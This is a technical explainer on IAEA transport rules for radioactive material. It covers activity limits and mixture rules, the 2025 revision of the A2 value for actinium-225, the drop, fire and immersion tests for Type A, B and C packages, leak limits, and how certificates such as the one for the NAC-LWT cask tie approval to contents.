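Σ (special form activity ÷ A1) + Σ (other activity ÷ A2) ≤ 1

Suppose a package holds 0.1 TBq of special form cobalt-60 and 0.3 GBq (0.0003 TBq) of dispersible actinium-225. The cobalt uses 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25 of the allowance, and the actinium uses 0.0003 ÷ 0.0007, or about 0.43. The total is about 0.68, so a Type A package is enough. The actinium accounts for 0.3% of the activity but 63% of the allowance used.

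This sum determines only the package type. Without shielding, the cobalt would give a dose rate of 23 mSv per hour at one metre. The limit at that distance is 0.1 mSv per hour unless one consignor has exclusive use of the vehicle, so the shielding must reduce the dose rate by a factor of 230.

The mixture rule is in one way stricter than the Q system behind it, which never adds the doses from different exposure routes. The rule adds each radionuclide's fraction of its limit, even though one limit may come from external radiation and another from inhalation.

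The IAEA also gives a formula for a mixture's own limit, which is useful for comparing the mixture with the other thresholds in the table:

Limit for the mixture = 1 ÷ Σ (fraction of the activity ÷ limit for that radionuclide)

A consignor who knows which radionuclides are present, but not how much of each, may group them and apply the lowest limit in the group to the group's total activity. Waste containing caesium-137 (A2 of 0.5 TBq) and strontium-90 (0.1 TBq) in unknown proportions would be treated as all strontium-90. If the waste is mostly caesium, this allows only about a fifth of the activity that a full analysis would.

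### Dilute material and contaminated objects

The IAEA allows some material to travel in industrial packages based on its concentration of activity rather than the total. A shipment of uranium ore or a drum of cemented waste may contain many times A2, but a person nearby could inhale only a little of it if the drum burst. The two categories are low specific activity (LSA) material, in which the activity is thinly spread, and surface contaminated objects (SCO), which are non-radioactive objects with radioactive material on their surfaces.

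There are three groups of LSA material:

- LSA-I includes ores and unirradiated natural uranium.
- LSA-II includes other solids and gases with an average of up to 0.0001 A2 per gram, and liquids with up to a tenth of that.
- LSA-III includes solids other than powders, such as waste set in concrete, with up to 0.002 A2 per gram.

The LSA-II limit for solids is consistent with the Q system's assumption that a person inhales at most 10 milligrams of dust. At 0.0001 A2 per gram, that much dust contains a millionth of A2, the same intake as from a full Type A package in the assumed accident. A 200 kg drum at this concentration holds 20 A2, but inhaling its dust should be no more dangerous than inhaling the release from one Type A package.

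Gamma radiation adds up over the whole load, so a concentration limit does not control it. The IAEA therefore also limits the dose rate three metres from the unshielded contents to 10 mSv per hour, about what one A1 of bare cobalt-60 would give at that distance. An industrial package can hold far more alpha activity than a Type A package, but not much more of a strong gamma emitter unless the material shields itself. According to WNTI, the 2025 Edition adds requirements for carrying LSA material and contaminated objects above this dose rate in Type B(M) packages.

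The limits for contaminated objects apply to the activity on each square centimetre of surface. SCO-I allows up to 4 Bq per square centimetre of loose beta and gamma contamination on the surfaces people can reach, and SCO-II allows up to 400. A third class, SCO-III, covers objects too large for any package, such as an old steam generator from a power station. These objects travel with their openings sealed, under a transport plan that every country on the route has to approve.

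The group then determines which industrial package to use. LSA-I solids need an IP-1 and LSA-II solids an IP-2, the next grade up. LSA-II liquids and gases need an IP-3, but an IP-2 is enough if one consignor controls the whole vehicle and its loading. The riskier materials also have a limit on total load. For example, a lorry may carry no more than 100 A2 of liquid or combustible LSA-II material, however many packages it is divided among.

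Experts have argued about these categories for decades. Pierre Malésys, a consultant to WNTI, recalls that his first IAEA meeting, in 1993, was about how to classify LSA material and reached no conclusion. In November 2025, the agency's transport safety committee agreed that the question needed further work.

### Actinium-225 and the 2025 limits

Because most of these thresholds are multiples of A1 or A2, a revised value can change the package type required for an otherwise identical shipment. One example is actinium-225, which is used in targeted alpha therapy. In this approach to cancer treatment, a selective carrier, such as a peptide, delivers alpha emitters to their target (IAEA, 2024).

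Suppose a producer ships 5 GBq of actinium-225 in solution. Under the 2018 Edition, the A2 for actinium-225 was 0.006 TBq (6 GBq), so the shipment was 0.83 A2 and could go in a Type A package. The 2025 Edition lowers A2 to 0.0007 TBq (0.7 GBq), so the same solution is now 7.1 A2 and needs a Type B package. The limit was probably lowered for the same reason as the limit for lead-212, since actinium-225 also has a decay product that emits very energetic alpha particles.

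The producer could instead divide the solution among eight Type A packages. This is legal even if all eight travel in the same van, because A2 applies to each package separately. It offers less protection than a Type B package, since a crash that broke all eight open would release as much as if one package had held all the solution. The producer could also seal the actinium in a special form capsule, because its A1 has risen from 0.8 to 4 TBq, but the recipient would then have to cut open the capsule to make the drug. Individual patient doses are in the megabecquerel range and still fit easily in a Type A package, so the change mainly affects bulk shipments from producers to the laboratories that prepare the drugs.

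According to Giantelli, Australia and Canada objected while the IAEA was drafting the new edition, commenting that the revised values would hinder the development of targeted alpha therapy. In a later round, Canada and the United States asked the IAEA to leave the A2 values unchanged for six radionuclides, including actinium-225, lead-212 and astatine-211.

The IAEA went ahead. According to Giantelli's summary of its justification, it argued that the old values were incorrect and underestimated doses by more than a factor of ten for ten radionuclides. Actinium-225 is not one of the ten, but by the new calculation, a package filled to its old limit would still expose a bystander to eight or nine times the dose criterion. The IAEA also pointed out that 35% of A2 values would rise, including those for widely shipped radionuclides such as iodine-131 and technetium-99m. It warned that leaving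 out the corrected values could damage its reputation and public confidence in governments.

The warning about reputation is the weakest of these arguments, because it would support adopting almost any recalculation. The argument about dose is much stronger. The objections, as Giantelli reports them, concern the effect on treatment and do not identify an error in the new figures. Keeping six old values for medical reasons would also have made A2 less useful as a unit of hazard, because one A2 of actinium-225 would have been several times more dangerous than one A2 of cobalt-60. If regulators want to make cancer drugs easier to ship, they could openly relax the requirements for those shipments and leave A2 as a measure of harm.

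The industry remains worried about the new A2 values. Brown (2026), in *3rd International Workshop on Medical Radioisotopes Supply*, describes a meeting in Paris in April 2026 where he spoke for WNTI. He told the audience that A2 had fallen by more than 99% for some therapy isotopes, such as lead-212, and several people expressed concern. Nuclear Medicine Europe, an industry association, said its two main transport concerns were the new A2 values and carriers refusing or delaying shipments. CORAR, a North American association of isotope producers, was keen to work with WNTI through the IAEA's task group on A1 and A2.

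Speakers at the meeting expected the use of therapeutic isotopes to grow by about 30% a year over the next five to ten years, and around 250 clinical trials were under way. But both of the newer therapies Brown lists as approved use lutetium-177, whose A2 rose from 0.7 to 0.8 TBq. The burden of the change will fall mostly on treatments still in development, and it is hard to estimate. Brown suggested that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which hosted the workshop, might have data showing the harm to new cancer treatments, so the industry was evidently still assembling its case.

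### Which limits apply in late 2026

Few shippers have to use the new values yet, because the international transport codes still follow the 2018 Edition. The IAEA's *Draft Safety Requirements* (2024), a table of comments on the draft and replies to them, explains that the revision was scheduled to meet the submission deadline for the United Nations' model rules on dangerous goods. The codes for each mode of transport draw on those model rules, so they will take longer to change.

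Canada adopts new IAEA editions automatically. According to the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada, an amendment takes effect two years after publication or six months after it is available in both English and French, whichever is later. The 2025 values therefore cannot apply there before December 2027.

The United States has no such timetable. In June 2026, FindLaw's copy of the federal rules still listed an A2 of 0.006 TBq for actinium-225. In 2025, Giantelli said only that the NRC and the Department of Transportation would assess the new edition for possible changes. In Japan, the National Maritime Research Institute (2023) began studying the effects more than two years before the IAEA published the edition, sending shippers a questionnaire with the old and proposed values.

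Even after a country adopts the 2025 Edition, many shippers will be able to keep using the old limits during a ten-year transition. The IAEA allows this until 31 December 2035 for packages that meet earlier editions, subject to conditions on the packaging. In late 2026, the 5 GBq shipment can therefore still travel as Type A in the United States and Canada, and under the international codes, and in some places that could remain true until the end of 2035. Producers planning new facilities have more reason to worry than those shipping today, since a plant that opens in 2030 will probably still be operating when the old limits expire.

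### Unlisted radionuclides and unknown contents

Some radionuclides have no A1 or A2 in the IAEA's table. A consignor can have values calculated for one of these, but every country on the route must approve them. The consignor can instead use a default limit, which needs no approval but is usually far lower.

During the drafting, Switzerland pointed out that the working group had already calculated and checked values for many unlisted radionuclides, but shippers could not use the values without this approval. The IAEA accepted the Swiss proposal to publish more of these values, subject to its transport committee's agreement, and the 2025 Edition has a longer list in a new appendix. One addition is cerium-134, with an A2 of 0.3 TBq. The default for a radionuclide that emits only beta or gamma radiation is 0.001 TBq, so the listing raises the limit 300-fold.

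The same defaults apply when the consignor does not know what the material is. This can happen with old laboratory waste or a source that has lost its label. The limits depend on what the consignor can establish about the radiation:

| What the consignor knows | Default A1 (TBq) | Default A2 (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Only beta or gamma emitters are present | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Alpha emitters are present, but no neutron emitters | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
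| Neutron emitters are present, or there are no relevant data | 0.004 | 0.00008 |

A jar of unidentified powder with a total activity of 1 GBq (0.001 TBq) would count as 12.5 A2 if nothing else were known about it. That is too much for a Type A package, so the consignor would need a Type B package or would have to divide the powder among 13 Type A packages. If measurements show that the powder contains alpha emitters but no neutron emitters, it counts as 3.3 A2. If they show only beta and gamma emitters, it is exactly 1 A2 and fits in a single Type A package. If a laboratory identifies it as cobalt-60, it is 0.0025 A2, and a Type A package could hold 400 times as much.

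The default limits are low because they have to be safe for almost anything the jar might contain. For harmless contents they are much lower than necessary, which gives consignors a reason to pay for an analysis. The default limits are the part of the classification procedure that comes closest to choosing a package without knowing what will go inside.

Because the defaults set a limit on activity, the consignor still needs a measurement of the total activity or at least a reliable upper estimate. A stronger package may not help, because the contents of a Type B package must match those specified in its certificate, and someone has to confirm before each shipment that it contains no other radionuclides. A consignor whose unknown powder exceeds the Type A limit will therefore usually have to identify it or divide it into smaller loads.

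## The drop, fire and immersion tests and what counts as passing

The package type determines which tests a design has to pass. The IAEA fixes the heights, temperatures and times, so a package for a hospital cobalt source and one for spent fuel undergo the same fire test. The table lists the main tests in the 2025 Edition.

| Package type | Tests |
|---|---|
| Excepted and IP-1 | None |
| IP-2 | Drop of 0.3 to 1.2 m; stacking |
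| IP-3 and Type A | Drop of 0.3 to 1.2 m, stacking, and a 6 kg bar dropped from 1 m, each after a water spray |
| Type A for liquids and most gases | As above, plus a 9 m drop and the same bar dropped from 1.7 m |
| Type B | Type A tests for solids; 9 m drop or 500 kg falling plate; 1 m drop onto a steel bar; 30 minutes at 800°C; 15 m of water for 8 hours; 200 m of water for 1 hour if the contents exceed 100,000 A2 |
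| Type C | Type A tests for solids; 9 m drop, falling plate, pointed probe and 60 minutes at 800°C; 90 m/s impact; 200 m of water for 1 hour |

Most of the reasons for these figures are in the IAEA's (2022) guide to its 2018 Edition. The guide to the 2025 Edition was still in preparation when that edition came out.

### Excepted, industrial and Type A packages

An excepted package must meet only the general design rules that apply to every package. It must be easy to handle and tie down, its bolts must not work loose under vibration, and its materials must not react with each other or with the contents. If it travels by air, it must also withstand temperatures from −40 to +55°C and low cabin pressure.

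A Type A package has to survive rough handling and bad weather. Testers first spray it with the equivalent of 5 centimetres of rain an hour for at least an hour. This matters mainly for cardboard and other materials that soften when wet, and a manufacturer of steel drums can usually satisfy the requirement by argument. Three tests follow, on one specimen or on three separate ones:

- **Drop.** A package lighter than 5 tonnes falls 1.2 metres. The height decreases in steps to 0.3 metres for packages of 15 tonnes or more, because people are less likely to drop a heavy package from a height. Light fibreboard and wooden packages also undergo 0.3-metre drops onto their corners or rims.
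- **Stacking.** The package carries five times its own mass for 24 hours, or a pressure of 13 kilopascals over its area if that is greater. For a 10 kg box with a base 40 centimetres square, five times its mass is only 50 kg, but the pressure rule requires about 210 kg.
- **Penetration.** A 6 kg steel bar with a rounded end falls 1 metre onto the weakest part of the package. In its guide, the IAEA compares this to a blow from the handlebar of a bicycle.

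Liquids and gases escape more easily than solids, so packages for them are also tested with a 9-metre drop and a 1.7-metre fall of the bar. A gas package that fails at all will lose everything inside, so the IAEA compensates by making failure less likely. It exempts packages for tritium and the noble gases from these extra tests because of how these gases deliver a dose. A package for liquids also needs either enough absorbent to soak up twice the contents or a second container around the first.

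To pass, a Type A package must not lose or disperse any of its contents. After the three basic tests, the highest dose rate on its surface must not have risen by more than 20%. A package that starts below 0.05 mSv per hour is instead allowed a rise of up to 0.01 mSv per hour, because 20% of a very low dose rate would be an unreasonably small limit.

The IAEA has never set a leak rate that counts as "no loss or dispersal" for Type A packages. Testers can fill the package with a harmless substitute, put it in a vacuum and look for leaks, or weigh it before and after the test. These methods are crude, but the contents limit means a small leak they miss would do little harm.

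### The accident tests for Type B packages

A Type B design must pass the Type A tests for solids and a further set that represents a severe accident. The same specimen goes through the drops and then the fire, because a real fire would probably start after the crash had damaged the package. Testers order the drops to leave the package most vulnerable to the fire.

In the impact test, the package falls 9 metres onto a hard, flat target and lands at 13.3 metres per second (48 km/h). The test is less demanding for a light package, which has less energy to absorb, so some light packages undergo a crush test instead. A 500 kg steel plate, one metre square, falls 9 metres onto the package as it sits on the target. For a 100 kg package, the plate delivers five times as much energy as the package's own fall would.

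The crush test replaces the 9-metre drop if the package weighs no more than 500 kg, is no denser than water and holds more than 1,000 A2 of dispersible material. Fissile packages within the same weight and density limits undergo it whatever their activity. The IAEA added the test in 1985, after studies of land accidents found that light packages were more likely to be crushed by other cargo than to hit something hard. Packages for plutonium powder, for example, are often light because alpha emitters need little shielding.

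In the puncture test, the package falls 1 metre onto the end of an upright steel bar 15 centimetres across. Landing squarely on the bar is not always the worst case. With some designs, a tilt of 20 to 30 degrees does more damage because the edge of the bar starts a tear. For a package with lead shielding between two steel shells, the IAEA gives a formula for a first estimate of how thick the outer shell should be:

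t = 2148.5 × (w ÷ s)^0.7

Here t is the thickness in centimetres, w is the mass of the package in kilograms and s is the tensile strength of the steel in pascals. A 20-tonne package made with steel that has a tensile strength of 400 million pascals would need an outer shell about 2.1 centimetres thick.

The fire must surround the package for 30 minutes with an average temperature of at least 800°C. In a typical test, the package stands 0.6 to 1 metre above a pool of burning kerosene that extends 1 to 3 metres beyond the package's sides. A much larger pool could leave too little oxygen in the middle, making the flames there cooler. Each square metre of a cool package initially absorbs about 60 kilowatts, based on the IAEA's figures for flames and surfaces. That is roughly 75 times the strongest sunlight designers must allow for.

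Testers must not cool the package after the fire or put out any parts still burning. They keep measuring until the temperatures and pressures inside start to fall, because heat can keep moving inwards after the flames are out. Lead shielding needs particular care because it melts at 327°C. The molten lead can run out through a crack left by the drop, or expand and burst its steel casing. Even if it stays inside, it may leave a gap in the shielding when it cools, and designers find it hard to predict where.

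The last test is immersion under 15 metres of water for 8 hours. Testers may use a fresh specimen, since a package is very unlikely to go through a severe crash, a long fire and deep water in the same accident. The IAEA chose 15 metres because engineers estimated that the water near most bridges, roads and harbours was shallower.

A package with more than 100,000 A2 must also withstand an hour under 200 metres of water, which is about the depth of the continental shelf. Studies of sinking ships had found that a large spent fuel package lost on the shelf could expose people to radiation for a long time through seafood. The effects of losing one in deeper water were far smaller. The IAEA introduced this test for spent fuel in 1985 and extended it to all large quantities in 1996.

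A package passes the 200-metre immersion test if its containment does not rupture. Some water may leak in and carry dissolved material out, but the solids have to stay inside so that a salvage crew can recover the package.

### The hard target and the worst angle

In the drop tests, the package hits an "unyielding" target and has to absorb nearly all the impact energy itself, whereas ordinary ground would give way and absorb part of it. The IAEA considers a target unyielding if making it any stiffer would not significantly increase the damage to the package. One suitable target is a steel plate 4 centimetres thick set on a concrete block, with a combined mass at least ten times that of the package. For a 100-tonne spent fuel package, that means a target of at least 1,000 tonnes.

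A package can therefore hit a softer surface at a higher speed and suffer the same damage. In its guide, the IAEA gives the ratio between the two speeds for several surfaces. It derived these ratios for aircraft accidents, so applying them to the 9-metre drop gives only a rough indication:

| Surface | Ratio of speeds | Speed that matches the 9 m drop |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete road or runway | 1.1 to 1.4 | 53 to 67 km/h |
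| Surface about as hard as the package | 2 or more | 96 km/h or more |
| Water, hit by a spent fuel package | 7 to 9 | 340 to 430 km/h |

Energy rises with the square of speed, so a ratio of 2 means the package absorbs only a quarter of the energy of the crash. The 9-metre drop is therefore equivalent to a very fast crash into soil or water. The margin is much smaller for concrete, and a direct hit at motorway speed could be worse than the test, but in many road accidents the vehicle would crumple first and absorb some of the energy.

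The hard target also makes the tests repeatable. Soil varies from place to place and behaves differently under objects of different shapes, but a package dropped onto an unyielding target in Japan should suffer the same damage as one dropped in France. The target is easy to model too, because engineers don't have to calculate how the ground deforms.

The package has to land at whatever angle does the most damage to the containment, the shielding or the arrangement that prevents a chain reaction. A package can be too badly dented to use again and still pass.

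The worst drop angle may put the load on a lid, valve or lifting point. For long, thin packages, it may be a slight tilt, so that one end hits first and the other slams down harder. If a test damages a specimen too much for it to be dropped again at another angle, designers need more specimens, or calculations showing that the other angles would do less harm.

### Where the 9-metre drop and the 800°C fire came from

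In 1961 the IAEA required packages to protect their contents in a "maximum credible accident". It later abandoned the phrase because engineers could not derive a single standard from it. If two countries disagreed about which accidents were credible, neither had much reason to accept a design the other had approved. Fixed tests solved this problem and gave designers definite figures to calculate with.

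According to the IAEA's guide, the height of the puncture drop and the shape of the bar were matters of engineering judgement. The IAEA did not originally derive the mechanical tests from accident studies, but later studies found that the tests represented very severe accidents.

The fire test represents a tanker accident in which a large amount of liquid fuel flows around a package and burns there. Petroleum fuels release similar amounts of heat, so the severity of such a fire is fairly predictable. The IAEA uses 800°C as an average over the whole fire, though parts of it can be hotter.

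Some fires last longer than the test's 30 minutes. The IAEA argues that much of the fuel in a large fire burns inside its tank or drains away, and that a package in a long fire would probably be lying on the ground or partly behind wreckage. It would then absorb heat more slowly than in the test, where flames surround it on all sides, so the total heat absorbed could be similar.

### Type C packages

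The IAEA used accident statistics to set the Type C impact speed. Analysts converted the speeds of aircraft crashes into equivalent speeds against an unyielding target and plotted how often each occurred. The curve bends sharply at about 90 metres per second (324 km/h), and about 95% of accidents fall below that speed. Designing for a much higher speed would make packages heavier and more expensive while protecting against few additional accidents.

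An impact at 90 metres per second has about 46 times the energy of the 9-metre drop. A package would have to fall more than 400 metres to reach that speed, so testers may use a rocket sled, a cable system or an air gun. A package that fell out of an aircraft at high altitude could reach a higher speed, but it would be unlikely to land on anything as hard as the test target.

A second specimen undergoes the 9-metre drop, the crush test, a puncture-and-tearing test and a 60-minute fire. The puncture-and-tearing test represents wreckage breaking through the package. If the package is lighter than 250 kg, a 250 kg steel probe with a narrow, cone-shaped tip falls 3 metres onto it. A package of 250 kg or more falls 3 metres onto the probe instead.

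The IAEA allows a separate specimen for the 90 m/s impact because very fast crashes tend to scatter the fuel, which then burns over a wide area without surrounding the package. Designers must also show that the package would not overheat if the crash buried it.

### Tests for particular contents

The manufacturer tests special form material separately, without the package. The capsule or solid has to survive a 9-metre drop, a blow equivalent to a 1.4 kg weight falling 1 metre, and 10 minutes at 800°C. Long, thin sources also face a bending test. After each test, the manufacturer soaks the specimen in water, and no more than 2 kBq may leak out, which for americium-241 is two millionths of A2.

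The capsule tests are less demanding than the accident sequence for a Type B package because the manufacturer can use a new specimen for each test, so no single capsule has to go through a fire after being dropped.

The "low dispersible" solids that can travel by air in Type B packages undergo the Type C fire and 90 m/s impact tests without packaging. In each test, they may release no more than 100 A2 into the air as gas or fine particles. This limit is far higher than the one for a Type B or Type C package, presumably because the package would hold back some of the release in a real crash.

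Packages for 0.1 kg or more of uranium hexafluoride usually have to withstand an internal pressure of 2.76 megapascals, a drop of 0.3 to 1.2 metres and the 30-minute fire. These requirements exist mainly because uranium hexafluoride reacts chemically with moisture in the air.

For fissile material, designers must show that a chain reaction could not start even if damaged packages were side by side. They find a number N such that 5N packages remain safe after the Type A tests and 2N remain safe after the accident tests, assuming the worst arrangement and amount of water. Dividing 50 by N gives the package's criticality safety index. The indexes of all the packages on an ordinary vehicle may total no more than 50.

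If N is 10, for example, each package has an index of 5 and the vehicle can carry ten. The designer has shown that 20 badly damaged packages would be safe together, so there is a safety factor of two even if a crash damages every package on board.

### When calculations and models can replace a test

The IAEA lets designers show that a package would pass by testing a full-size package or a scale model, by comparing the design with a similar one that has already passed, or by using calculations that are reliable or err on the side of caution. Most applications combine several of these methods.

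Scale models work well for drops. A quarter-scale model of a 100-tonne package weighs about 1.6 tonnes. If it is made of the same materials and falls from the same 9 metres, it hits the target at the same speed and experiences the same stresses as the full-size package. The forces are one-sixteenth as large and the decelerations four times as large. The puncture bar has to shrink too, from 15 to 3.75 centimetres across.

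A scale model doesn't reproduce a full-size drop exactly. A package keeps falling while it crumples, which adds a little energy. A quarter-scale model crumples over a quarter of the distance, so it gains proportionately less energy this way, and testers may have to raise the drop height to compensate. The IAEA recommends a scale of at least 1:4, and usually full-size tests for packages of up to a tonne.

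Seals are harder to scale because a leak depends on details such as the roughness of the metal. Engineers can measure how far the lid and bolts moved on the model, work out the equivalent movement at full size, and test a full-size seal with that much distortion.

Fire tests on scale models are also hard to interpret. Heat travels through a quarter-scale model about 16 times faster, so the same fire makes the inside much hotter than it would be at full size. According to the IAEA, calculation is the most common method for the fire test. The designer has to check the computer program against problems with known answers and include the damage from the drops in the calculation.

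A calculation can miss a weakness that the designer did not think to include, while a test shows only what happened to one specimen at one angle. Testing also makes later changes harder to justify, because the original result cannot show how a new lid or different contents might change the outcome. Designers can predict the effect of a change more easily if they have a model checked against real drops.

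Tests normally use dummy contents that match the mass, stiffness and position of the real ones. The gaps around the contents should match too, because a heavy item that can slide inside the package may hit the lid just after the package lands.

### How much a Type B package may leak

For Type B packages, the IAEA replaces "no loss or dispersal" with numerical limits. After the Type A tests, the package may lose up to a millionth of A2 per hour. After the accident tests, it may lose up to one A2 in a week, and the dose rate one metre from its surface may not exceed 10 mSv per hour. The package must meet the leak limits without relying on filters or mechanical cooling.

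The limit for krypton-85, a noble gas found in spent fuel, is higher, at 100 TBq in a week. US regulations, in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), have the same accident limits but give the krypton figure as 10 A2, which equals 100 TBq under the older A2 of 10 TBq.

The accident limits used to depend more on the contents. In 1973 the IAEA allowed the dose rate to rise to 100 times its value before the accident, based on a specified radionuclide. This was unrealistic for packages designed to carry other radionuclides, so in 1985 the IAEA switched to the fixed limit of 10 mSv per hour. It also relaxed the leak limit, which had been much stricter than the standards for severe accidents at nuclear power stations.

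Measuring the leak of each radionuclide directly would be impractical, so testers usually measure how fast a harmless gas escapes and calculate the radioactive release from that. Suppose the gas inside a package contains 1,000 A2 per cubic metre. Each cubic millimetre then contains a millionth of A2, so the package may lose one cubic millimetre an hour in normal conditions. After an accident, it may lose one litre in a week. The IAEA generally treats a package as leaktight if it loses about one cubic millimetre of gas every three hours, measured at atmospheric pressure, a rate that would satisfy both limits in this example.

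Type B(M) packages for solid low specific activity material or contaminated objects are exempt from these leak limits. Instead, they must lose none of their contents in the Type A tests, and any material that escapes in the accident tests counts towards the 10 mSv per hour limit. This is reasonable because the activity in such material is spread so thinly.

### Why the accident limit is one A2

The accident limit of one A2 makes Type A and Type B packages roughly equal in the harm they could do. A severe accident could break open a Type A package, but the package would contain at most one A2 of dispersible material. A Type B package may hold many thousands of times more, but an accident as severe as those the tests represent should release no more than one A2 in a week.

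A Type B package with 100,000 A2 of caesium-137 in dispersible form holds 50,000 TBq, or about 16 kg of caesium. After the accident tests, the package may lose one part in 100,000 in a week, which is 0.5 TBq or about 0.16 grams. A full Type A package of caesium-137 contains the same amount. In normal conditions, the Type B package may lose only 0.5 MBq an hour, and at that rate it would take more than a century to lose one A2.

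The permitted release is the same no matter how much the package holds, so a package with a larger load may release only a smaller fraction of it. A package holding 200,000 A2 may release only one part in 200,000.

The limit on external radiation is stricter for Type B packages. After the accident tests, a Type B package may give no more than 10 mSv per hour at one metre, while a full Type A package that lost its shielding could give about 100.

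Equal releases can give different inhalation doses. In the Q system, only 0.1% to 1% of the contents of a broken Type A package becomes fine enough to breathe. Material escaping through a damaged seal on a Type B package could be mostly gas and fine dust, because larger pieces would not fit through the gap.

In an extreme case, one A2 of americium-241 could escape all at once as breathable dust. The Q system assumes that a bystander inhales between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of airborne material, which here would give a dose of 5 to 50 Sv. If the release were spread evenly over the week, half an hour's exposure would give 15 to 150 mSv, a range that includes the Q system's criterion of 50 mSv.

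The two package types are therefore equally safe only if the leak is slow or people move away quickly. The IAEA acknowledges that a leak is unlikely to be steady and could be concentrated in a short period after the accident. It assumes that people nearby would leave quickly or work under the supervision of radiation specialists, so their doses would probably stay below the annual limit for workers. That is reasonable for a crash involving spent fuel, which would bring a large emergency response, but it means Type B safety depends partly on what people do after the accident.

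The comparison also depends on how a package behaves in an accident worse than the tests. If the caesium package lost 1% of its contents, it would release 1,000 A2, as much as a thousand Type A packages could hold. The IAEA expects packages to fail "gracefully", with leaks that grow gradually as accidents become more severe. Designs include safety margins, many metals stretch considerably before they break, and regulators are reluctant to approve materials that fail suddenly.

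The IAEA acknowledges that there is very little data on packages tested to failure, although the available results support its expectation that packages fail gradually. The safety of a Type A package does not depend on gradual failure, because the limit on its contents also limits how much it can release.

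## How far approval of a package is independent of its contents

The drop, fire and immersion tests are much the same whatever a package carries, but that does not mean a regulator can approve a package without knowing what will go inside. The test conditions, the pass criteria and the approval itself depend on the contents to different degrees.

The test conditions are the part of approval that depends least on a package's contents. But the contents determine whether some tests apply, such as the crush and deep-immersion tests, and affect the fire test. Under paragraph 728 of the IAEA regulations, the designer must allow for heat from the contents, which may have warmed the package well before the fire.

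A Type A package may lose none of its contents, whatever they are. For Type B packages, the IAEA sets the leak limit in multiples of A2, so the same leak can pass with one material and fail with another. Suppose a designer calculates that 0.01 TBq would escape in the week after the accident tests. If the material is cobalt-60, with an A2 of 0.4 TBq, the release is one-fortieth of the limit and the package passes. If it is americium-241, with an A2 of 0.002 TBq, the release is five times the limit and the package fails. The IAEA can write this rule in advance, but the designer must know the radionuclide to apply it.

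Approval varies most of all. Some designs need none, and others need a certificate that names the contents.

| Design or shipment | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Excepted, industrial and Type A packages without fissile material or uranium hexafluoride | Nobody; the consignor keeps the evidence |
| Special form capsules | Country of origin |
| Type B(U) and Type C packages | Country of origin |
| Packages for 0.1 kg or more of uranium hexafluoride | Country of origin, in most cases |
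| Type B(M) packages and most packages for fissile material | Every country on the route |
| Special arrangements | Every country on the route |

### Designs that need no certificate

A consignor can use an ordinary Type A design without approval from any authority. Paragraph 801 requires only that the consignor show documentary evidence, on request, that the design meets the rules. The consignor is often not the manufacturer, so a hospital that returns an old source in a drum it bought, for example, needs to be able to produce the drum maker's test results.

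The authority may inspect this evidence but does not have to see any of it before the first shipment, so a mistake in the tests could go unnoticed for years. The limit on the contents makes this tolerable, because even a badly designed package can release no more than A1 or A2.

An authority must certify the design of a special form capsule before a consignor can rely on the higher A1 limit, even though the consignor can self-declare the package around it. This division makes sense because the capsule justifies the higher limit.

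A consignor may not put just any material below the limit into a self-declared package. Under paragraph 502, which applies to every package type, someone must confirm before each shipment that the package contains only the radionuclides specified for the design, and that the contents are in the specified physical and chemical form. A Type A box designed for solids cannot carry a liquid, even if the activity is far below A2. But the maker of the box can add a new material to the specification by preparing the evidence itself, without waiting for a regulator.

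### What a certificate covers

Designers of Type B and Type C packages must apply for a certificate. The application describes the radioactive contents in detail, including their physical and chemical state and the kind of radiation they emit. It also includes engineering drawings, test results or calculations, and instructions for using and maintaining the packaging. Under the 2025 Edition, every applicant must justify how the design allows for ageing. WNTI notes that this requirement previously applied only to packages intended for shipment after a period in storage.

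The certificate then specifies the authorised contents, with their form, activity and, for fissile material, mass. Under paragraph 432, the contents must match this specification, so a material the certificate does not cover must not travel in the package, even if it is less radioactive than all the authorised contents.

The NAC-LWT, a steel and lead cask made light enough for an ordinary truck, shows how detailed these specifications can be. It weighs up to about 24 tonnes, of which the contents and the basket that holds them account for less than 2 tonnes. The July 2025 version of the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance for Radioactive Material Packages* for this cask runs to 36 pages and lists 23 kinds of contents, including fuel from power stations and research reactors, liquid uranyl nitrate, and capsules of strontium fluoride. Each kind has its own limits on quantity and often on heat,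 and many have their own basket or canister.

Even the cask's official type depends on its contents, although the steel and lead stay the same. With most contents, it is a Type B(U)F package, where F stands for fissile. It must be marked Type B(M) when it carries rods that produce tritium, and it is marked Type B(U), without the F, when its contents are not fissile.

### Why the contents matter

**Decay heat.** A Type B package has to contain and shield its contents after a week unattended in sunshine at 38°C. Heat from the contents can melt them or the shielding, open gaps as different metals expand by different amounts, and speed up corrosion. The NAC-LWT may carry strontium fluoride capsules that give off 2,400 watts in total, but mixed-oxide fuel rods from Los Alamos may give off no more than 25 watts. The lower limit is probably just the most heat that the applicant expected from those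 rods, and does not mean that the cask would fail at 26 watts.

The heat limit also depends on where the contents sit in the cask. The cask can hold 42 elements of fuel from DIDO-type research reactors. Each may produce up to 25 watts if the fuel in the top basket is at least 9.4 centimetres below the lid, but only 18 watts if it is closer. The certificate does not give the reason, but extra heat near the lid could damage the seals.

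Radiation splits water and some other materials into gases, including hydrogen, that can build up in a sealed package. When the NAC-LWT cask carries uranyl nitrate solution, the shipment must be completed within three months of closing the inner containers. The NRC accepts that hydrogen will stay below 5% during that time, roughly the concentration at which it can burn in air.

The IAEA limits the normal operating pressure of a Type B(U) package to 700 kilopascals, about seven times atmospheric pressure. Before the NAC-LWT first carries tritium-producing rods, it must pass a water-pressure test at about 3,100 kilopascals. The high pressure probably explains its Type B(M) marking, because the IAEA allows B(M) designs to depart from the 700-kilopascal limit if the countries concerned agree.

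Paragraph 614 requires packaging materials to be compatible with the contents and designers to consider how the materials behave under irradiation. Radiation can make rubber and plastic seals brittle, and a corrosive liquid can attack a metal that a dry solid would not damage. The inner containers for uranyl nitrate may hold the solution for no more than 15 months in total, and nobody may refill them after 12 months. A drop test on a new specimen with dummy contents would not reveal this slow damage.

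The thickness of shielding a package needs depends on how much radiation the contents emit, and the material depends on the kind of radiation. Lead stops gamma rays well but does little against neutrons. Water slows neutrons down so that boron can absorb them. The NAC-LWT cask therefore has a layer of lead about 15 centimetres thick and, outside it, a tank for a mixture of water, antifreeze and boron. The NRC requires the tank to be full when the cask carries most kinds of spent fuel, but not when it carries irradiated metal hardware, which mainly emits gamma rays.

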